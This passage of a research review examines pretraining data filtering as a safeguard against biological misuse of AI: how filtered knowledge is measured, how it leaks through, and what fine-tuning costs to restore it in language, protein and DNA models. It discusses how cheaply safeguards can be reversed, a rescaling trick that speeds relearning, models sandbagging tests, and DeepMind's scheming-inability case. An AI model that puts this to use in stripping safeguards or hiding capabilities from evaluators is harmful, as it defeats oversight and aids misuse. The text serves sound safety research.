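where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C counts arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning a model 400 times as large on the same text therefore takes about 400 times as much computing, provided that the model uses all its parameters for every token. In the experiments so far this term has been small, at less than $100 for a successful run on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A developer can also try to raise it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text and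 also trained the model, during pretraining, to predict such text badly. Teaching it medicine afterwards took more fine-tuning than filtering alone would have required.

Skill works more like a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands. People who can remove refusal training can therefore also fine-tune a filtered model, so they need little extra skill to overcome filtering. What they mainly need in addition is the right data.

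| Situation | Largest part of the cost |
|---|---|
| The material is in public databases, as viral protein sequences are | Computing, or skill for a beginner |
| The material is scattered or unpublished, or only an expert could select it | Data |
| Somebody has shared a finished dataset, but the model is very large | Computing |
| Somebody has shared a restored model | None, since later users only download it |

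Restoring the filtered knowledge is a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Something similar is probably true of filtering. An experienced virologist can manage without the model's help, and a novice may be unable to act on it. Filtering should most hinder the people in between, who could follow a model's advice but could not assemble the data to restore the missing knowledge.

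### When disclosure brings no repair

Security engineers favor disclosure largely because it leads to repairs, and the analogy with filtering is weakest on this point. Shevlane and Dafoe examined how AI researchers borrowed the security argument for disclosure in 2019, when critics used it against OpenAI's decision to delay releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The makers of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, justified publishing it partly by arguing that security through obscurity is ineffective.

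Shevlane and Dafoe answered that the argument depends on conditions that software usually meets and other fields may not. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gains little time. Biology often lacks the first three conditions. HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote, decades after researchers had identified the virus. Publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous may help an attacker immediately without giving defenders a fix.

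Physical security can have the same problem. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Knowledge about nuclear weapons favors attackers even more. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

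Lewis and colleagues describe how hard the choice is in biology. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper raised the possibility that smallpox could be altered to defeat its vaccine. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone were not enough, which encouraged work on antiviral drugs. Publication did bring a defensive response, but developing a drug takes far longer than fixing a program.

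Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, find the same contrast in current policy. A White House order of June 2026 invites AI developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think this period is useful for repairing software but a poor measure of readiness in biology. Computer security has established routines for reporting a flaw privately, coordinating the repair and then warning the public. Biology has parts of such a system but no settled procedure for dangers that an AI model uncovers.

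Demonstrating a weakness carries a different risk in biology than in computer security. The Radboud researchers proved their attack on the MIFARE Classic by opening locks in their own building. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises anyone who finds a gap in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA to take as few steps as possible toward making anything harmful, because a working demonstration can add to the danger and may be a crime.

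Secrecy is still not reliably safe. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin against it existed yet. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins. The secrecy had delayed the discovery of a mistake, as security engineers would have predicted.

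Whether a developer should be open about its filtering depends on what it would disclose. Publishing the withheld data would not help fix any flaws, so the caution customary in biology makes sense for the data. Publishing the method, error rates and test results could expose mistakes that the developer can correct in its next model, which is the usual benefit of openness in computing. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this, releasing the code but withholding the removed documents.

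### How filtering does on the four security tests

If the knowledge is really absent from a filtered model, disclosing every detail of the filter does not by itself supply it. Whether the model passes the test of full disclosure then depends on how hard the knowledge is to restore. The model fails where the withheld data is easy to obtain, as with viral proteins. It could pass where only a few experts could assemble the material and nobody has yet shared it.

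Filtering fails the renewal test for open-weight models. It does only slightly better for models on a developer's servers, because strengthening the filter requires retraining the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies the main limitation of this kind of training as the computing power and large datasets it requires. Even a retrained model remains vulnerable to anyone who can fine-tune it on the same facts.

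Outsiders could check a filtered model more easily than the MIFARE Classic, since examining open weights takes no acid or microscope, but most developers don't give them enough information. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. They add that some major developers legally or technically obstruct good-faith testers, which recalls NXP's attempt to stop the Radboud paper. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a developer show that it had excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but these still take far too much computing for training runs of trillions of tokens. Filtering as most developers now do it therefore fails this test, although the models from O'Brien and colleagues show that it can pass.

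A developer that runs the model on its own servers has other defenses besides the filter. It can screen requests and close suspicious accounts, so a gap in the filter need not lead to harm. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening software, so the same filtered model can pass this test as an online service but fail it as a download.

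## How a developer can tell what a filtered model does not know

A model may do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge, because the questions are poor, or because nobody asked in a way that brought the answers out. A developer who assumes a low score means ignorance without ruling out the other two explanations can unintentionally mislead customers and regulators. The mistake does more harm if the low score then becomes a reason to skip other safeguards.

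### A reduction of one third

Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment shows how much a reported result depends on the way it is calculated. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and drew the filtered documents from a larger pool so that both models learned from the same number of documents. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the set of tests that includes WMDP-Bio. At the chosen filter setting, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the team reports as a 33% reduction.

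The team counts only the points above the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore removed a third of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 percentage points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

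Both models could answer only a small share of the questions without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, its accuracy is k + 0.25(1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. By this estimate, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model could answer 7.7%. The filter therefore removed about four correct answers per 100 questions and left about eight.

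Anthropic ran the test on medium-sized models. A model that knows 12% of the answers has little knowledge for a filter to remove, so the result can't show how much the same filter would remove from a model that knew most of them. The evidence about side effects is more reassuring. The team found no significant drop on tests of code, prose and general academic knowledge, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

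### The best classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of recognizing harmful documents. They had no labelled examples to test the methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version of the same model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

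The team graded most of its classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description of forbidden content, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

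Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team ran the small classifier over everything and, in one variant, added the winner as a second step. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The increase may be noise, but the filter didn't work, and the team went back to the small classifier alone.

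Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and that a classifier learns the nuances better from examples. The classifier's excellent grade did not predict what models would learn from the filtered data, and the team found this out only by training them. Finding a mistake this way is expensive. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may notice bad filtering only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

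The experiment has a further weakness, because WMDP supplied both the questions behind the synthetic harmful documents and the final test for the models. The classifiers could miss a hazardous subject that WMDP leaves out, and the test would not reveal it. The team read samples of the real documents that its classifiers had flagged and found the kind of content it wanted to remove. This checks only precision, because reading flagged documents can't show what the classifiers failed to flag.

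### What a score on WMDP-Bio measures

WMDP-Bio scores are hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, while their unfiltered model, which was trained on a great deal of biology, scored 53%.

To find questions whose answer choices reveal the correct one, the team showed three other language models the four choices without the question. Random guessing would score about 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is less likely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before the test became public. All three models got the same 405 questions right. The team removed these from the full set of 1,273, which left a "robust" version of 868.

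The second corrected version is a *cloze* test, which presents each answer to the model separately instead of showing all four together. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. This format can't include questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as one that offers "Both A and C", so the team dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

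| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 giveaway questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

By Anthropic's formula, the strong filter's measured effect depends heavily on which questions are scored. The filter removed 46% of the baseline's lead over guessing on the full test and 47% on the robust questions, but all of it on the cloze questions.

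The cloze result is probably closer to the truth. The robust version excludes only questions that all three models could answer blind, so it still contains some that one or two could answer blind, and these may account for much of the filtered models' remaining lead. But the cloze test is also harder. Even the baseline scored only 36%, and a model with patchy knowledge could easily score no better than chance.

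O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored low because they had seen too little exam-style text, which the filter might have removed along with the biology. They fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions and the gap between them barely changed, so a lack of exam-style text doesn't explain the low scores.

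The right target score is sometimes higher than 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 questions from *WMDP-Cyber*, the companion test on hacking. The researchers judged 20 of them to be harmless, such as one asking which command compresses files. They calculated that a model that had lost all the dangerous knowledge, but still did as well as before on the harmless questions, would score about 30%. A developer who pushed the score down to 25% would be removing ordinary computer skills.

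Even a flawless multiple-choice test is weak evidence of practical ability. Picking the right answer out of four is easier than producing it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological misuse may also require interpreting images and using software tools. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, compares multiple-choice and free-response tests, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. Filtering whole documents and filtering single tokens both lowered scores on two medical exams to around chance. The models then answered common health questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers roughly tenfold, while document filtering had a milder effect. Two models with nearly the same exam scores can therefore differ noticeably in how much they can tell a user.

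### How knowledge gets past a filter

A filtered model can most easily learn the removed material from documents the filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately let through a fixed percentage of the Spanish stories to imitate a classifier's mistakes. Letting through even a few quickly improved the models' predictions of Spanish text.

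The blocklist in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment flagged 98% of the target documents in the team's tests. Its precision was only 44% on the more varied of two test sets, so more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. The 98% figure may overstate how much hazardous material the filter catches, because the test documents were mainly scientific papers, papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. A hazardous web page that used none of the listed terms could not have been in the test, so nobody knows how many of those pages the filter missed.

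Hazardous material can also appear in documents about something else. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter discarded only the articles that Wikipedia's own software classed as biology. A stricter one also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and its model knew less biology, evidently because articles on those other subjects contained some. Models can learn even from very small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

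Filters may work less well in languages other than English. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a collection of English web pages, so their results don't show how well the method would work on Chinese or Russian text. A list of English terms would presumably miss much of it. Casper and colleagues name the internet's many languages as one of the unsolved problems of filtering at scale.

A model might also work out a missing fact from the data that remains. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places identified only by number. One training example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single distance revealed which city it was. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a common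 local food. No training document stated any of this about City 50337, and the test questions included no distances.

The same team trained models on the results of single coin flips, and the models could then state whether a coin was biased. Others learned a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs and could write down its definition. But they failed on some functions, and the researchers describe the ability as unreliable, especially when smaller models have to learn complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the team gave to both.

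These experiments made the inference easier than it would be in ordinary pretraining. The model trained only on consistent clues, about 5,000 for each hidden city, whereas clues to a laboratory procedure would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that current models would do better. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts stated in earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they see later. Harmless facts from pretraining could therefore help a filtered model make sense of fragments it learns in fine-tuning.

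### When imperfect labels are good enough

A filter doesn't have to catch everything to be useful. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of mistakes by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels and training models of up to 521 million parameters using the altered labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when errors were rare, but adding more made less difference once they were common. Their best classifier was wrong about 11% of the time, judged against their reference labels, but the filter built on it was still highly effective in their main experiments.

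A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold at which it removes text. This discards a lot of harmless text too, but it should discard a larger proportion of the hazardous text. Suppose an aggressive filter removes 99% of the hazardous text and 60% of the harmless text on related subjects. The model can then learn from 40% of that harmless text but only 1% of the hazardous text. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from what remains, and their results came closer to this as the models grew. The aggressive filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

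Randomly flipped labels are an easier test than real mistakes, because a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of document every time. If it misses everything in one language, it may leave a whole body of knowledge in the training data. Rathi and Radford tested systematic errors in another experiment by training a strong classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at judging single tokens but worse at judging whole documents. Developers who filter by document, as O'Brien and colleagues did, therefore have less reason to expect a strong classifier to correct bad labels.

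Researchers disagree about how much label errors will matter in larger models. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite work on data poisoning, the planting of malicious text in training data, which found that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that filtering works better in larger models, but they accept that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

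### Evidence that a model cannot do something

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the term *inability argument* for a case that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing stopped it. Developers of filtered models want to make this argument, but a low test score supports it only if the model was doing its best, because a model that refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms may score as badly as an ignorant one.

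The number of questions matters as well. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a risky model would give a harmful answer to a share p₁ of prompts and an acceptable one to a smaller share p₀. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the tester should multiply the odds that the model is the risky one by

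[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is risky to about a fourteenth. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of their earlier value, so a tester who began at 50–50 should still put the chance of a risky model at about 43%. A clean result is therefore good evidence only about common failures, and the catastrophic ones may be rare.

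A better test can provide far more evidence than a longer one. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed nine times in ten against a risky model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models provides no evidence about which one is being tested, however high its success rate.

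For the same reason, resistance to further training is stronger evidence of ignorance than a low score. A little fine-tuning on unrelated text often restores suppressed knowledge, so a short run that restores nothing suggests that the knowledge was absent. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers that make this argument, and they suggest using the test for closed models too, since the developer can run it before release. However, a long course of fine-tuning on hazardous text could teach the subject even to an ignorant model, so success would not show that the model already had the knowledge. It is more useful to compare how fast the filtered model learns with how fast a model known never to have seen the subject learns.

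Testers also need to try as hard as likely attackers would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether their tests match that effort. One company received half marks because it listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use among its methods but did not explain why these would be enough. For open-weight models, testing has to include fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that even then, failed attacks set only a lower limit on what the worst attack could achieve.

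Formal calculations cannot settle whether a test measures the right thing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of *scheming*, or covertly working against their developers. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence with probabilities. This helped them organize their thoughts but not reach a verdict, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests captured the ability in question and whether the results would hold in real use. Both doubts also apply when WMDP-Bio is used to test filtered models.

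Resistance to training can also mislead testers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling a model's weights can make it learn faster or slower without changing its answers. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the models from O'Brien and colleagues and found that this could erase or even reverse the difference in learning speed between the filtered and unfiltered ones. Slow relearning may therefore come from how the weights are arranged instead of from missing knowledge. Rosati and colleagues don't conclude that filtering is useless, but they argue that any guarantee must hold for the fastest-learning arrangement an attacker could reach with little effort. A developer who offers slow relearning as proof of ignorance would have to look for that arrangement, test it, and publish the training settings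 so that others can try to beat the result.

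## What it costs to train the missing knowledge back in

Researchers measure how much training it takes to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning a filtered model on text about the subject and testing it at intervals. The result they report depends on when they stop. In some experiments, they stop after a fixed amount of training and measure how much the model has learned. In others, they continue until the filtered model matches an unfiltered one of the same size, which is possible only if someone has trained that unfiltered model.

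### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for a fixed amount of training, two passes through the biology papers that the makers of WMDP distribute. This came to 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Two of their four runs adjusted all of the model's weights, and the other two used LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. Mixing in ordinary encyclopedia articles did not make the attack stronger.

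The choice of text favored the attacker, because the models were trained on a collection that includes papers the test's makers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. A real attacker would rarely have text so well suited to the purpose. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless report that the filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Researchers had seldom tried attacks this long. Among ten earlier studies that the team compared, the longest attack lasted 3,000 steps and the other nine lasted 1,570 or fewer.

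The attack with harmless Wikipedia articles used the same settings, and it undid circuit breaking but not filtering. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so a company could accidentally remove the protection from a model that relies only on circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, the length of the longest attack they ran. They report no full recovery at that point. With the same text and settings, full recovery might take 11,000 steps or many times more. Maiwald and colleagues write that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the performance that filtering removed, but O'Brien's paper does not support this reading. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms.

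### Fifty dollars or tens of thousands

The computing for such an attack is cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs and estimate that one run adjusting all the weights would need close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100.

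The usual formula for training compute gives almost the same answer:

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

The attack takes a little over ten hours on one processor running at about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume in their own experiments. Training the original model took about 15,600 processor-hours, so the attack used less than a thousandth of that.

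O'Brien and colleagues did not report a full recovery, so the $50 is the price of running their attack, and reversing the safeguard completely might cost more. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some would-be attackers lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

O'Brien and colleagues emphasize the cost of the training text. They infer from WMDP's budget of over $200,000 that the text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This is compatible with the $50 estimate, which covers only the fine-tuning run. If the text cost $20,000, fine-tuning would add 0.25%. The attacker's total cost therefore depends mainly on whether they have to pay for the text, which already existed in this experiment.

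Running the attack for another 10,000 steps would cost only another $50 or so. But the first 10,000 steps had already taken the models through the whole collection twice, so an attacker who wanted to teach them anything new would need more documents. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into a hazardous dataset and its usefulness for fine-tuning is poorly understood. If a hastily assembled collection worked nearly as well as an expert one, their estimate of the attacker's costs would be far too high.

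### An attempt to raise the price

Teaching a model false information might slow an attacker down more than keeping the model ignorant. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other was close to nonsense, with constant references to high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the last phase of training for some filtered models, then attacked those models.

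The models seemed to relearn the subject slightly more slowly, at least on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the false documents were more likely to raise scores than lower them. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to exploit patterns in the test questions. It also thinks rewriting each paper separately failed to give the models a consistent set of false beliefs. It found no convincing evidence that the false documents added anything to filtering.

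Filtering training data adds little protection when the target is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one. An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests needs only examples of compliance, which are easy to write, whereas teaching it virology requires texts on virology.

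Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across several studies. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering seems to give a model lasting protection, while filtering out a simple tendency or a niche scientific topic does not. The examples of niche topics come from research on biological models, where an attacker can often use related material that the filter did not remove.

### Why a filter takes more from a larger model

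Filtering had the greatest effect in the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained. Replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder made pretraining more than 7,000 times less efficient at teaching that model medicine, while removing whole documents made it about 30 times less efficient.

The ratio measures how ignorant the filter left the model, not how much computing an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. A model that learned medicine 7,000 times less efficiently in pretraining does not need 7,000 times the computing to learn it later, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned English and a good deal of science, and the attacker can train it on medical text alone.

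Roland and colleagues also found that filtering had a larger effect as models grew from 50 million parameters to 5 billion, and they suggest why. A small model is still learning general patterns of language, which it can learn from any text, so it loses little when a developer removes virology. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so its further progress in predicting virology papers depends increasingly on having read other virology papers, which filtering removes from its training data.

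Protein models show the same pattern. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models rank mutations, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and one no better than chance scores 0. From the smallest model (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), the average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viruses. On other proteins, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones.

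Stricter filters also removed more knowledge, though with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the strictest of four filters discarded 42 times as many proteins as the mildest, but increased the loss in viral prediction by a factor of only about 1.6.

### The price of full recovery in protein models

To measure how much fine-tuning a complete recovery takes, Maiwald and colleagues trained two models at every size: one on data without any viral proteins or their close relatives, and a twin on the unfiltered data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 of the missing viral sequences for 5,000 steps, about 1.3 billion tokens, and compared them with their twins along the way. A model counted as recovered at the first comparison where it equaled or beat its twin.

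The table shows the cost for two tasks, predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and ranking viral mutations. For most entries, Maiwald and colleagues report the number of operations, which the table converts to dollars at the paper's rate for its largest model, $4 per hour on an Nvidia H100 processor.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
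| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. At 3 billion parameters, it ran the first test at only four points, so that range is very wide.

The prediction costs are for the group of viruses on which predictions took longest to recover, mostly unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Predictions for the more worrying groups recovered sooner. At 650 million parameters, the model caught up on pathogens from official control lists for about $4 to $6. It had already caught up on influenza A and the other viruses that infect humans by the first comparison, for no more than $2.

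The recovered models were close substitutes for models trained on unfiltered data. After further training on laboratory measurements, the largest models of both kinds had average scores on unseen viral data within 0.001 of each other. But after all 5,000 steps, the recovered models still scored lower than the unfiltered models on some individual sets of mutations, by up to 0.136. Fine-tuning on viruses also made the models slightly worse at predicting other proteins, though this loss was small compared with the gain on viruses.

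These figures could be too low for models trained for longer. Maiwald and colleagues stopped pretraining after 150,000 steps, whereas ESM-2, the model family they copied, was trained for 500,000. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so a fully trained model might have more to recover. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the difference between sizes may be due to chance.

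The cost estimates could also be too high, because the team tried only one method, fine-tuning all the weights on the missing sequences. Rosati and colleagues used a rescaling trick to speed up relearning in the *Deep Ignorance* models, which suggests that attackers may have cheaper options.

### Does a larger model need proportionally more retraining?

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical research papers until the models caught up with unfiltered ones. They measured the computing this took as a share of each model's pretraining total, and the share fell as the models grew. But in Maiwald and colleagues' work on proteins, larger models needed a larger share.

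The disagreement comes largely from how the two teams set their pretraining budgets. Rathi and Radford followed the common practice of increasing the amount of text roughly in proportion to model size. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. As these invented figures show, the same amount of training to restore the knowledge can therefore be a falling share of the pretraining budget in one experiment and a rising share in the other as models grow.

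| | Small model | Model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to restore the subject | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share of pretraining, with 100 billion tokens for each model | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Share of pretraining, with 2 billion and 20 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.2% |

In both cases the larger model needs four times as much text. The attacker pays for that text and the computing to process it, so the total amount of text is more informative than the share.

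Larger models needed more tokens to regain the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, because larger models learn more from each training step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had left them further behind their counterparts trained on unfiltered data.

The evidence that this continues at larger sizes is weaker than the headline result suggests. The reported compute implies that the 150-million-parameter model needed 260 to 390 million tokens to recover, the 650-million one 920 million to 1.05 billion, and the 3-billion one 790 million to 1.3 billion. The last two ranges overlap, so the number of tokens may have stopped rising. The dollar cost still rose because each token takes about four times as much compute in the 3-billion model as in the 650-million one.

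Roland and colleagues instead fine-tuned every model on the same 512 passages from each missing subject, about half a million tokens. Larger filtered models resisted this attack better than smaller ones. This is encouraging if the attacker has very little data, but O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attack. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power would recover part of the capability.

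The comparison between filtering and unlearning also depends on what level of performance counts as recovered. Rathi and Radford tested a leading unlearning method called RMU, which trains a finished model to respond to a subject with random internal signals. To fully restore their largest models' normal performance on medical text, they needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after the token filtering that used placeholders.

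By this measure, document filtering has a far smaller advantage than the tenfold one O'Brien and colleagues report over circuit breaking. The experiments differ in several ways, including the subject and the defense they compare with filtering. The early part of the attack probably matters too, because the RMU model's errors fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. The 1.5-fold difference therefore understates how much an attacker who would settle for partial recovery gains by attacking an unlearned model rather than a filtered one.

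### Restoring viruses to a DNA model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this protection holds up in the 7-billion-parameter version. Its set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how deadly a strain is.

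Wei and colleagues first tested whether an attacker needs data on the particular virus of interest. They fine-tuned the model on all but one species in each of two groups of closely related human viruses, a papillomavirus genus and a herpesvirus genus. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on one H100 processor, which costs less than $3 at the price Maiwald and colleagues use.

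Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing papillomaviruses by about 20%, but the model still did worse on them than on harmless DNA. For the herpesviruses, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

The protein experiments fit this pattern. When Maiwald and colleagues removed some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families. Knowledge of one virus seems to transfer easily to close relatives but poorly to distant ones. Removing a single species therefore gives little protection, while removing a whole family forces an attacker to find data on that family. Maiwald and colleagues take this as support for controlling access to data on dangerous families.

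Restoring Evo 2's ability to predict the effects of mutations took more training. Wei and colleagues found that 2,000 steps of fine-tuning raised its average score from 0.034 to 0.164 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The run took 28.9 processor-hours and cost about $116 at the same price. The final score was close to that of ESM-2, which had learned from viral proteins. They call the correlation modest and say that nobody could readily exploit the model's current abilities to cause harm.

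Wei and colleagues also scored models more generously than Maiwald and colleagues did. A model can rank mutations backwards, which gives a negative correlation. Wei and colleagues ignored the sign, so a backward ranking counted in the model's favor, while Maiwald and colleagues let it lower the average. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Not all of this required fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues also trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's internal signals into a prediction, on 5,600 laboratory measurements of mutations. Applied to the original Evo 2, the probe scored 0.159 on the remaining measurements, almost as high as the fine-tuned model's score on the full set. A similar probe predicting how deadly influenza strains are in mice reached a correlation of 0.46, and fine-tuning the model on influenza sequences first improved this by only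 about 5%.

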